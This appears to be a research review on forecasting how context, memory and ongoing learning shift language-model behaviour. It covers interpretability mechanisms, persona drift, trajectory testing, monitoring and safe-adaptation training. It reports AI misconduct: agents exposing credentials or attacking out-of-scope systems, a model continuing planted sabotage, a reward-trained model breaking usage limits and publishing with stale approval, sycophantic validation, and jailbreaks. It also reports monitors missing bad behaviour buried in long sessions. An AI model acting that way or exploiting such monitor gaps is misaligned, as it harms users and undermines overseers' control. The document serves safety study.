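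The tool-using agents come closer to a change in disposition. After weeks of routine work, an agent might write a script that checks whether a system is running and save a note on how to use it. In a later session, it follows the note and exposes login details. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that frequent contact with login details makes them seem normal to the agent, and that safety instructions have less influence as its memory grows. But the note contains a faulty procedure, so the agent could just be following bad information.

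These studies used memories from ordinary or simulated work, whereas *DriftGuard* (2026) deals with memories that attackers plant. Mallen's scenario depends on how many new cases each affected session causes, and none of the results measures this. An experimenter could measure it by giving one agent a harmful long-term aim, letting 50 others read the notes it leaves in a shared memory, and counting how many adopt the aim and write similar notes.

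## Can knowledge of the mechanisms predict how context will change behaviour?

Before releasing a model, a developer would like to know how it will behave in contexts that nobody has tested. Counting how many agents pick up a harmful aim from shared notes would show only what happened in one experiment. Researchers who understood what a context does inside the network might be able to predict its effect without testing it, as an engineer can calculate the load at which a beam will bend.

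Success would mean forecasting in writing, before the run, how often a behaviour will occur in a context that is longer than the tested ones or different in kind. For example, a developer might predict that an agent will attack systems outside its task in 5% to 10% of 500-step sessions, then run 200 such sessions and count how many include such an attack.

Explaining a change in behaviour afterwards is much easier than predicting it. Mythos 5's caution stayed near zero after one compaction and returned after another. One can suggest a reason for each result, but similar reasons would have been available if the results had been reversed. Fitting a curve is also easier than predicting, because a formula with a few adjustable numbers can pass close to every measured point and still miss the next one. Knowing the mechanism helps the developer predict a new model's behaviour only if the forecast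 is more accurate than assuming that the model will behave like the old one.

### Heads that continue a pattern

The best-understood mechanism is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explained how two attention heads in different layers work together to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text mentions "Priya Raman" and later reaches the word "Priya" again:

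1. A head in an earlier layer has already copied into each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for "Raman" therefore records that "Priya" came before.
2. At the second "Priya", the induction head searches for vectors with a record that matches "Priya", and finds the one for "Raman".
3. The induction head makes "Raman" more probable as the next token.

This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A looser version, which matches similar tokens instead of identical ones, could continue more abstract patterns. The researchers found one such head that helped a model translate.

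"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers, many of them at dozens of points during training. Early in training, every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using its context, and induction heads formed at the same time. When the architecture was changed so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, and the paper presented it as a hypothesis that induction heads account for most of their in-context learning.

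Olsson and colleagues wrote that in-context learning matters for safety because it makes a model's behaviour after a long context harder to anticipate, even if the context only locates a behaviour the model already has. They saw no sign of mesa-optimizers in their models.

In a replication published alongside the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of each head in a two-layer model with an idealised rule. The rule "look at the previous token" reproduced 99% of what the earlier head contributed to the model's predictions. A simple induction rule reproduced about 65% of what the induction head contributed, and extending it to include longer matches raised this to about 75%. Even in a network far smaller than any chatbot, about a quarter of the induction head's effect was still unexplained.

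We can also predict something accurately and learn little from it. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This score was about the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. Someone could have forecast the next model's score with some confidence without knowing whether that model would copy insults from its prompt.

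### Vectors that stand for a task

In 2023, two groups found that a model can pack what it has learned from a set of examples into a single vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such vectors as follows:

1. They ran a model on prompts with examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token.
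2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompts, replaced one head's output with its recorded average, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. They repeated this for every head.
4. They added up the average outputs of the heads that had helped most. The sum is the function vector.

The researchers built each vector from just 10 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads. They then gave the model a single word without any examples and added the vector to its internal activity. Average accuracy over six simple tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. The vector for opposites also worked in the middle of ordinary sentences that looked nothing like the original prompts. The researchers counted only questions the model could answer when it had ten examples, so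 these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector reproduces.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave a model examples of a task with a dummy question and copied its internal state partway through the layers. They then inserted this state, the "task vector", into a run with a new question and no examples. This kept about 80% to 90% of the usual accuracy, compared with 10% to 20% for the question alone. They also inserted the vector for one task while giving the model examples of another. In three such pairs, the model did the inserted task 77% to 95% of the time, so the vector mostly overrode the examples.

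This looks promising for oversight, because if a thousand tokens of examples can be reduced to one vector, a monitor could read it to learn what the model is about to do. When Hendel and colleagues translated a French-to-English vector back into words, "English" was among the top ten, although it appeared nowhere in the examples. Their tasks all had one-token answers. But the vector exists only after the model has processed the context, so a monitor couldn't use it to predict the behaviour any earlier. An earlier prediction would require knowing how the model turns examples into a vector, a step that Hendel and colleagues say they do not explain.

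Experiments that remove attention heads give less consistent results. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to learn artificial sequences from their context. Removing the induction heads reduced performance to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without them but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

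Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, got a different answer on ordinary language tasks. They compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Because the two sets overlap slightly, Yin and Steinhardt removed each set while keeping the top heads of the other. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing heads at random, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. The difference grew with model size.

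Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement with earlier work to differences in measurement. Induction heads matter more than function-vector heads for predicting late tokens in a long text, but less for answering correctly after ten examples. Some function-vector heads also start out as induction heads during training, so earlier experiments that removed one kind had partly removed the other. This makes forecasting from these mechanisms risky, because the part of the network that explained small models on one measure mattered little for larger models on another.

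This evidence does not directly concern misconduct, and the heads that carry "give the opposite word" may not be the ones that carry "answer as the reckless adviser in this transcript would". *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports the closest removal test, on three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each fine-tuned on narrow data such as harmful medical advice. Restoring the original contributions of five attention heads in each copy reduced misaligned answers more than restoring randomly chosen heads did. A few heads can therefore matter for broad misconduct, at least when fine-tuning has caused it. To run the same test on in-context learning, researchers could leave the bad examples in the prompt and give selected heads the outputs they produce on a harmless prompt.

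### A formula for when behaviour tips over

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to forecasting a behaviour that matters for safety. It studies examples in the prompt together with activation steering, which means adding a vector for some trait to a model's internal activity while it runs. The paper proposes that examples are evidence for the trait, as in the Bayesian scaling law, while steering changes the trait's initial probability.

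Let $o$ be the odds that the model answers as someone with the trait would. With $N$ examples in the prompt and steering of strength $m$, the formula is

$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the log odds with no examples and no steering, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence. The exponent $\alpha$ makes each example count for less than the one before. If $\alpha$ were zero, every example would count equally, as in the simple odds calculation for the selection view.

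The table uses the invented values $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. The columns show the probability of an answer that fits the trait when steering subtracts 2 from the log odds, leaves them unchanged, or adds 2.

| Examples | Steered away from the trait | No steering | Steered towards the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
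| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

The trait becomes more likely than not where the log odds cross zero, which happens at

$$N^*=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With these values, $N^*$ is 64, 36 or 16, so the formula predicts sudden changes. With an empty prompt, changing the steering from one extreme to the other moves the probability by less than two percentage points, which a tester could easily overlook. With 36 examples in the prompt, the same change moves it from 12% to 88%.

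Bigelow and colleagues tested this on five sets of yes-or-no questions about whether a statement is something the model would say. Three sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two covered forms of nihilism. The prompts held up to 128 examples. The researchers fitted the four numbers to part of the data and used them to predict the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the tipping point. Two other small models gave similar results, although the tipping-point correlation for Qwen 2.5 7B was lower, at 0.91. Llama 3.1 70B also reached 0.98 for the probabilities, although it took on the traits after only a few examples.

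These figures are impressive, but the held-out data differed from the fitting data only in steering strength. The researchers fitted the formula separately to each trait, using prompts of every length they tested. They showed that it can fill gaps between measured points, but not that it can predict behaviour for a longer context or a new trait. High correlation is also a lenient standard, since predictions that were all too high by the same amount would still correlate perfectly with the results.

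A harder test would be to fit the formula to prompts with at most 16 examples and predict the result at 128. The invented numbers show why this is difficult. If $b$ were −7 instead of −6, the probability with no examples would be 0.09% instead of 0.25%, and the tipping point would be 49 examples instead of 36. Telling those two starting rates apart by counting answers would take thousands of trials. With yes-or-no questions, researchers can read the probabilities directly from the model, but they can't do this for a behaviour like attacking the wrong computer, which an agent can carry out in countless ways.

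The formula also fails in some cases. Very strong steering pushed answers towards 50%, whatever the prompt contained, and in one model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The terms that describe the context, $b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, were fitted only to the model's answers, so someone with no access to its internals could have fitted them equally well. The evidence from inside the model is that steering adds linearly to the log odds over a moderate range. This supports the Bayesian reading of what examples do, but it doesn't yet improve forecasts of their effect.

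### The Assistant Axis

A different approach is to look for a direction in the model's internal activity that shows how far the model has moved from its usual character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in *The Assistant Axis* (2026).

The researchers wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They asked the model 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model checked which answers actually played the role, and the researchers averaged the first model's internal activity over those answers to get one vector for the role. They did the same for the model's default character, the AI assistant. The Assistant Axis is the default vector minus the average of the role vectors.

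This direction closely matched the main way the roles differed. In all three models, consultants and reviewers were at one end, near the assistant, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures were at the other. The base version of Gemma had nearly the same main directions, so they probably come from pretraining, as the selection view suggests.

Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed the models away from the assistant's end, the models more often claimed to be someone else. Qwen, told to act as an economist, wrote that it was born in São Paulo. A stronger push made some models write mystical prose. Pushing towards the assistant's end made the models harder to jailbreak with prompts that assign them a harmful character.

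Lu and colleagues then followed the models' position on the axis through conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations of each of four kinds, using three other models in turn to play the user. In coding and writing help, the models moved slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved well away from it. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users.

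In one philosophical conversation, a user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen, by then far from the assistant's end, told the user they were not losing touch with reality. Context can also move the model back toward the assistant's end. In another conversation, a prompt made Qwen play a broker in inside information, and it freely answered unethical questions. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it was back in the assistant's range, and it refused a request about a fake passport in half of the replays.

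#### How well messages predict the position

To find what moves a model along the axis, the researchers converted about 15,000 user messages into vectors that represent their meaning and used these to predict the model's position in its next reply. The vectors accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position. The model tended to stay near the assistant when users asked for checklists, edits or technical explanations, and to be far from it when they disclosed emotions or demanded that it reflect on its own nature.

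The messages accounted for only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. We would expect a figure of around 10% even if the model's position depended only on the latest message, provided successive messages were similar, as they usually are in a conversation. This is because the movement between two replies would depend on the difference between two messages, and the calculation used only one of them.

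Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. If that is right, much of the drift in these conversations came from users writing increasingly intense messages, and less of it from a change building up in the model. Forecasting would also be easier in one respect, because a developer could estimate the model's position from a message without the whole history. The developer would still have to predict what the user will write at turn 12, which depends partly on what the model says at turn 11.

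Position on the axis predicts harm less well. In another experiment, the researchers used a first turn to put Qwen and the other models into one of the 275 roles, then asked a harmful question on the second turn. Position on the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers on the second at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the assistant's end very rarely gave any, so the axis is more useful for ruling out harm than for predicting it.

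#### Holding the model in place

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the drift with a method they call activation capping. If $h$ is the model's internal activity at some layer, $v$ is a vector of length one along the axis and $\tau$ is a chosen floor, the software changes the activity to

$$h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0),$$

where $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position on the axis. If the floor is 5 and the position is 3, the software adds two units of $v$ and brings the position up to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes.

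The researchers set the floor close to the assistant's average position and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60%. Scores did not fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In replays of the conversations about consciousness and isolation, the models with the floor hedged more and encouraged users to stay in touch with other people.

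A cut of 60% is large, but a jailbreak that worked 80% of the time would still work 32% of the time. Lu and colleagues also chose the floor and the layers by comparing settings on the same kinds of test, so the benefit on new prompts could be smaller. Capping is also a way to control behaviour, which doesn't require predicting it. The result still adds to the case for prediction, because it is evidence that the axis helps to cause the harmful answers and isn't merely correlated with them.

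### Reasons to doubt that forecasts will work

The models in these studies are small or old by the standards of 2026. Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models and no models that reason before answering, and they simulated the users. The conclusion about induction heads has already changed once with model size.

The length of a conversation may also change how it affects a model. A developer relying on the 15-turn conversations would have predicted that coding keeps a model close to its usual character, but most of the models that Ding and colleagues tested drifted in a much longer coding session. The average change ranged from −0.15 to +0.83 on their three-point scale, and neither a model's family nor whether it reasons was enough to predict the size of the change. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because one measured the model's internal activity and the other measured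 the manner of its answers, but the developer's prediction would still have been poor.

A single direction also leaves out much of the variation in a model's internal activity. Even the whole set of role directions in *The Assistant Axis* accounted for only 19% to 34% of that variation during ordinary chats. More specific directions may do better. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, built separate axes for deception and sycophancy by prompting models to play harmful and harmless characters. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect such behaviour. Across ten datasets, probes that used the character axes carried over to new data better than probes that used the raw activity. This is progress in detecting deception as it happens, which is easier than predicting how often it will happen.

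The hardest problem is feedback. The rate of a behaviour in use is an average over all the contexts $c$ that arise:

$$P(\text{behaviour})=\sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{behaviour}\mid c).$$

Knowing the mechanisms could at best let a forecaster estimate the chance of a behaviour in a given context. The chance that the context arises depends on users, tools and the model's earlier outputs. In a long unattended run like Mythos 5's, a forecaster would have to predict the contexts as well.

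Feedback does not always make the outcome less predictable. Ko and Geiping cite other writers' idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever mode training reinforced most. The idea fits their own debates between copies of one model. If it holds more widely, a forecaster might be able to predict how a model will behave by the end of a long unattended session, but not the steps that lead there.

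Small differences in the context can also have large effects. When Liu and colleagues compared harmful examples with harmful documents in Gemini, the gap in misconduct depended on which eight answers they used. It ranged from 11 to 41 percentage points for financial advice and from 20 to 44 for extreme sports. Someone who knew only that the context held eight pieces of bad financial advice could therefore mispredict the gap by 15 points or more.

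Forecasts of rates may still be possible. An insurer can estimate roughly how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over 100 random sets of examples, and these were quite regular. But an insurer has records of millions of houses that resemble next year's, while developers have no comparable records for a new model in a new kind of job.

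### What a decisive test would look like

Knowledge of the mechanisms can be used to make modest predictions about how context will change behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Qwen model's context contains 100 medical exchanges written as if Qwen had given the answers. The share of harmful answers is 0%, 75%, 90% or 100%. The model then answers questions that test for self-interest.

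The formula from Bigelow and colleagues can make a forecast for a design like this. In their derivation, examples that go against the trait cancel examples that fit it. If a share $h$ of the examples fits, the evidence is multiplied by $2h-1$:

$$\log o=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}(2h-1).$$

They tested only prompts in which every example fitted, so this would be a new prediction. The table compares the formula with a straight line between the two ends, using the same invented values as before and 100 examples.

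| Share of harmful examples | Forecast from the formula | Forecast from a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 75% | 27% | 74% |
| 90% | 88% | 88% |
| 100% | 98% | 98% |

A researcher could estimate the values from shorter prompts, publish the forecast and then run the experiment. In this example, only the result at 75% would separate the two forecasts. The researcher would also have to allow for grading errors. The study's classifier for medical answers caught 77% of the harmful ones, so a true rate of 27% would appear as about 21%. The formula could well fail here because it assumes that the examples show the behaviour being tested, but these examples are about medicine and the questions are about self-interest.

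A developer could test whether knowledge of the mechanisms helps by holding a forecasting contest on a new model. Each team would predict the rate of some misconduct at 500 steps. One team could examine the model's internal activity in sessions of up to 50 steps, another could see only the transcripts of those sessions, and a third would have only the previous model's results. The developer would then run 200 long sessions in which the agent's own actions fill most of the context. A measured rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about six points either way, so testing one behaviour could reveal a bad forecast but could not rank two good ones. The contest would therefore have to cover many behaviours.

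A test of whether knowledge of the mechanisms improves predictions should include some behaviours that never occur in short sessions, because looking inside the model could help most with those. Suppose that over 50 steps the log odds of an attack rise from −16 to −10. The chance goes from about one in nine million to one in 22,000, and 3,000 tests would probably find no attacks at either point. A team with only transcripts would then have nothing to extrapolate from. A team with access to the model's internal activity might detect the rise if it knew which direction to measure.

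## Can training and testing be extended to cover change after release?

A forecasting contest would test one new model once, but Pacchiardi and colleagues want such forecasts to become a normal part of testing. They argue that when a system keeps learning, testers should study its trajectory, meaning how its behaviour changes as it gains experience, instead of a single snapshot at release.

### Testing a path instead of a snapshot

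A system's internal state, $z_{s,t}$, includes its context, notes and weights. This state is far too large to compare between systems, so Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it in a behavioural profile, $b_{s,t}$. The profile describes the system's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses a request). They borrow the idea from psychology, which describes people by fairly stable traits because nobody can work from a person's genes and whole life history.

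A coding agent might fix 80% of bugs and break 1% of security rules at release, then fix 85% and break 4% after 200 turns. Each pair of rates is a profile, and the two profiles are points on the agent's trajectory. Two agents with the same profile can differ in what they could do next if one remembers a password or has permission to publish code. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat such facts and permissions separately from the profile.

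Ideally, testers would repeat their tests after every change, but this is impractical when each user's copy changes all the time. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two goals instead. Testers should map the profiles a system can reach, with the probability of reaching them in ordinary use and the effort an attacker would need. They should also forecast where one particular system is heading, given its history and its next inputs. The method has four steps:

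1. Testers put many copies of the system through long series of sessions in a sandbox. The inputs can follow a script, come from simulated users who react to the system, or depend on the system's own choices.
2. The copies learn as they would in real use, from their context, stored notes or changes to their weights.
3. At regular intervals, the testers pause the learning, run ordinary tests and record the profile.
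4. They use these records to train a monitor, a separate model that predicts later profiles from the current state and states how uncertain it is.

Pausing the learning is easy when a system learns only from text, because testers can question a copy, as Ding and colleagues and Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. The monitor is much less developed. Pacchiardi and colleagues, who report no experiments of their own, cite Bigelow and colleagues' formula as an example, but it has only been used to estimate values between measured points. They also warn that a system could behave differently if it recognised the sandbox as a test.

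### Two ways a forecast could fail

The first obstacle is chaos. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, which is why weather forecasts fail after a week or two even though the equations are well understood. If a difference starts at $d_0$ and grows at rate $\lambda$ per turn, a forecast stays within an acceptable error $D$ until turn

$$t^*=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{D}{d_0}.$$

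Suppose differences double every ten turns, testers can measure the state to within 0.1%, and they accept a forecast error of 10%. Their forecast then stays within that error for about 66 turns. Measuring the state ten times more precisely adds only about 33 turns.

Nobody knows whether language models behave like this. Dongre and colleagues found that divergence levelled off, but their conversations lasted eight turns, and they compared two different models. A direct test would be to start two copies of one model from almost identical contexts and measure how far they diverge.

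The second obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour it tends to keep once it settles into them. For example, an agent might settle into honest reporting if its first honest report earns thanks, but go on bluffing if an early bluff succeeds. If every sandbox run begins with an honest report that earns thanks, testers will never see the pattern of bluffing.

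One pair of runs that separate quickly can reveal chaos, and one run that settles into bad behaviour reveals a second attractor, but no number of good runs can rule out either problem.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to build systems that are easier to forecast. A developer could choose a contractive update rule, which brings different states closer together over time. The developer could also stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, or pause and reverse its learning when the monitor can no longer track it. A contractive rule makes behaviour more predictable but not necessarily better, because it could draw every copy towards the same fault. These measures are voluntary, and the researchers leave the question of how to require them to later work.

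They answer several objections. One is that current testing already explores what a model could become, through fine-tuning and red-teaming. They agree that the aim is similar, but point out that those tests don't use information about a particular deployment. Another is that researchers in traditional online learning already solve this problem by retesting after every learning step. That works for a system with a few well-defined tasks, but not for a general-purpose one that learns separately for each user. The most serious objection is that perhaps no general-purpose system that keeps learning can avoid both chaos and multiple attractors. They accept that this is possible and say that only experiments can settle it, so the proposal is a research programme, not yet a method developers can rely on.

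### What Anthropic does now

Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included internal use, which gives better evidence than an artificial test in one important respect, since a model can't behave well there merely because it has spotted a test. Some of Anthropic's automated tests could also start from copies of real staff sessions, which gave the model a history that no tester had written. In a related test, an outside partner had an early version of the model continue a research project that already contained small acts of sabotage. The early version was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage.

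These are partial steps towards testing trajectories. Anthropic says its audits provide less evidence about misalignment that appears only in narrow contexts, so it relies more on internal use and monitoring to detect it. But staff may not use the model in strange or extreme ways, and Anthropic admits that a change in their use, such as new software around the model, could bring out behaviour nobody had seen. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to misbehave only after it had built up memory over several sessions. The audit missed the misbehaviour, but monitoring detected it.

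Monitoring may work less well on long sessions. On 20 difficult cases, each run three times, Anthropic's monitor caught 87% of the bad behaviour. It caught 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless text came before the bad behaviour, and 32% when another 200,000 tokens were also added after it. Anthropic notes that the last setup is less realistic, because in practice it runs the monitor many times during a session.

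In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi explains that Anthropic judged the expected harm from unknown, context-dependent misalignment to be low, but was less confident of this than of its claim that severe misalignment across many contexts is very unlikely.

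thezvi thinks the conclusion is probably right but the argument weak, because it rests mostly on Anthropic's experience so far. He also doubts that the company would notice a problem, since it found its models' intrusions into real websites only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of old tests. Anthropic had said in April that its automated monitoring did not cover most evaluations, so the monitor may never have seen those runs.

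### Training a model to adapt safely

Developers could also try to train how a model adapts, so that it stays within limits while learning something new. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, using small agents that learn by trial and error while their weights stay fixed.

In one task, an agent looks for a goal on a 9×9 grid with 25 obstacles. It can see its own position but not the goal or the obstacles. It gets a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for each step onto an obstacle. The agent plays many episodes on the same grid with the full record in its context, so it can learn where the obstacles are.

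The user sets a cost budget, $\delta$, which limits the expected cost of each episode. The agent also receives the amount it has left. With a budget of 5, it has 3 left after hitting two obstacles. During training, the researchers maximise

$$\sum_k G_k-\lambda\sum_k\max(C_k-\delta,\,0),$$

where $G_k$ is the expected reward in episode $k$, $C_k$ is its expected cost, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If three episodes cost 9, 6 and 3 with a budget of 5 and $\lambda=2$, the penalty is $2(4+1+0)=10$. The cheap third episode does not make up for the other two. The researchers raise $\lambda$ while the worst episode is over budget and lower it when all of them are under.

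Moeini and colleagues trained the agents with goals and obstacles mostly near the centre of the grid, then tested them with both mostly near the edges. Rewards rose and costs fell as the agents gained experience. Agents with larger budgets took more risks and earned more, and nearly all episodes stayed within budget. The method also worked on simulated robots, where an agent trained to imitate records of other learning algorithms did worse. Two methods that updated their weights during the test did not learn to reduce their costs. Moeini and colleagues' agents did better with longer contexts, so a growing record of past actions can make an agent safer if it has been trained to use that record.

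The budget limits the average cost, so it doesn't distinguish rare disasters from frequent small harms. An agent with a 1-in-200 chance of causing a cost of 1,000 has an expected cost of 5, the same as an agent that hits five obstacles every time. The researchers prove that if an idealised version of their training settles, it settles on an optimal solution within the budget, but they do not prove that training will settle.

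### Following rules that change during a task

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) gave the language model Qwen3.5 4B tasks designed so that it could always finish within the rules but could earn a higher reward by breaking them. In one task, the model completed jobs partly by sending requests to an outside service, and it was allowed to send only a limited number.

Shen trained one copy of the model on task reward alone. For another copy, a program checked the record of each attempt and subtracted 1 from the reward if the model had broken any rule. If the best honest attempt earns 0.7 and the best dishonest one earns 1.0, the penalty reduces the dishonest reward to zero. This depends on reliable checking. If the program detected only one violation in five, the average penalty would be 0.2, and the dishonest attempt would still earn more on average (0.8) than the honest one.

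| Outside-service task, 48 attempts in each condition | Original model | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within the rules, tight limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done, tight limit (1 = all of it) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, wider limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on task reward made the model more productive and much less obedient. The copy trained with the penalty got little more done than the original under the tight limit. But it used the extra requests when the limit allowed them, so it had not simply learned to avoid making requests.

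The most relevant result comes from tasks whose rules changed partway through. In one example, the model had a passing test report and an approval to publish, but the owner then changed the testing rule and replaced the approval requirement. The copy trained on task reward alone published with the old approval, while the other copy first obtained a new report and approval. On 32 new tasks with changing requirements, the first copy completed 53.1% of attempts safely and the second 89.1%, although neither had trained on tasks of this kind. Part of that gap may exist because training on task reward alone made the first copy worse. In a harder set, where the approval created new obligations, the figures were 27.1% and 62.5%, so even the better copy failed in more than a third of attempts.

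These experiments differ greatly from ordinary use of agents. Moeini and colleagues' agents have roughly 200,000 parameters, while GPT-3 has about 850,000 times as many. Shen's are language-model agents, but he used one small model and simple rules, and suggests that larger models may start out safer. Both methods also need a program that can detect when something has gone wrong. Real environments often give no sign of this. PyPI, for example, at first accepted Mythos 5's malicious package. Users also have unwritten expectations, which a program can't check.

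Training on short sessions could also fail to carry over to longer ones. Anil and colleagues trained a model on prompts with up to ten bad examples, but additional examples still had an effect. A developer who trains an agent to follow changing rules over 50 steps would have to test separately whether it still does so after 500.

### What a developer could honestly promise

The easiest claim to support is one limited to the session length that was tested. If a developer ran 300 sessions of 300 turns each and found no serious violation, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such sessions contain one. The software would then end every session at turn 300. Microsoft's five-turn cap on Bing was a crude limit of this kind. The limit also has to cover memory, because an agent that reads notes it saved in an earlier session has not really started again. The 1% figure would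 apply only if real users did work similar to that of the simulated users in the tests.

Repeated testing during use would allow longer sessions. Every week, the developer could copy the context and notes of 300 randomly chosen agents out of 100,000, test the copies and delete them. If none failed, up to about 1,000 agents could still be faulty. This approach finds problems only after they have arisen, and they can develop between weekly tests. The agents at Hugging Face turned most of their discussion to the attack in less than 12 hours. The developer would also need access to users' private notes, which some customers would refuse.

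A forecast is the most useful promise a developer can make and the hardest to support. A developer might state that the model will break a security rule by turn 600 in between 1% and 4% of sessions, and that the true figure falls within its forecast ranges 90% of the time. Outsiders could check the 90% figure only after many such forecasts, and a track record from one model might not apply to the next.

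A developer could use forecasts to extend the tested limit. If sessions were capped at 300 turns, for example, it could publish a forecast for turn 600, run sessions of that length in a sandbox, and raise the cap only if the measured rate was acceptable and within the forecast range. If the rate was acceptable but outside the range, the developer would have a reason to keep the cap, because it would not yet understand how the extra turns affect the model.
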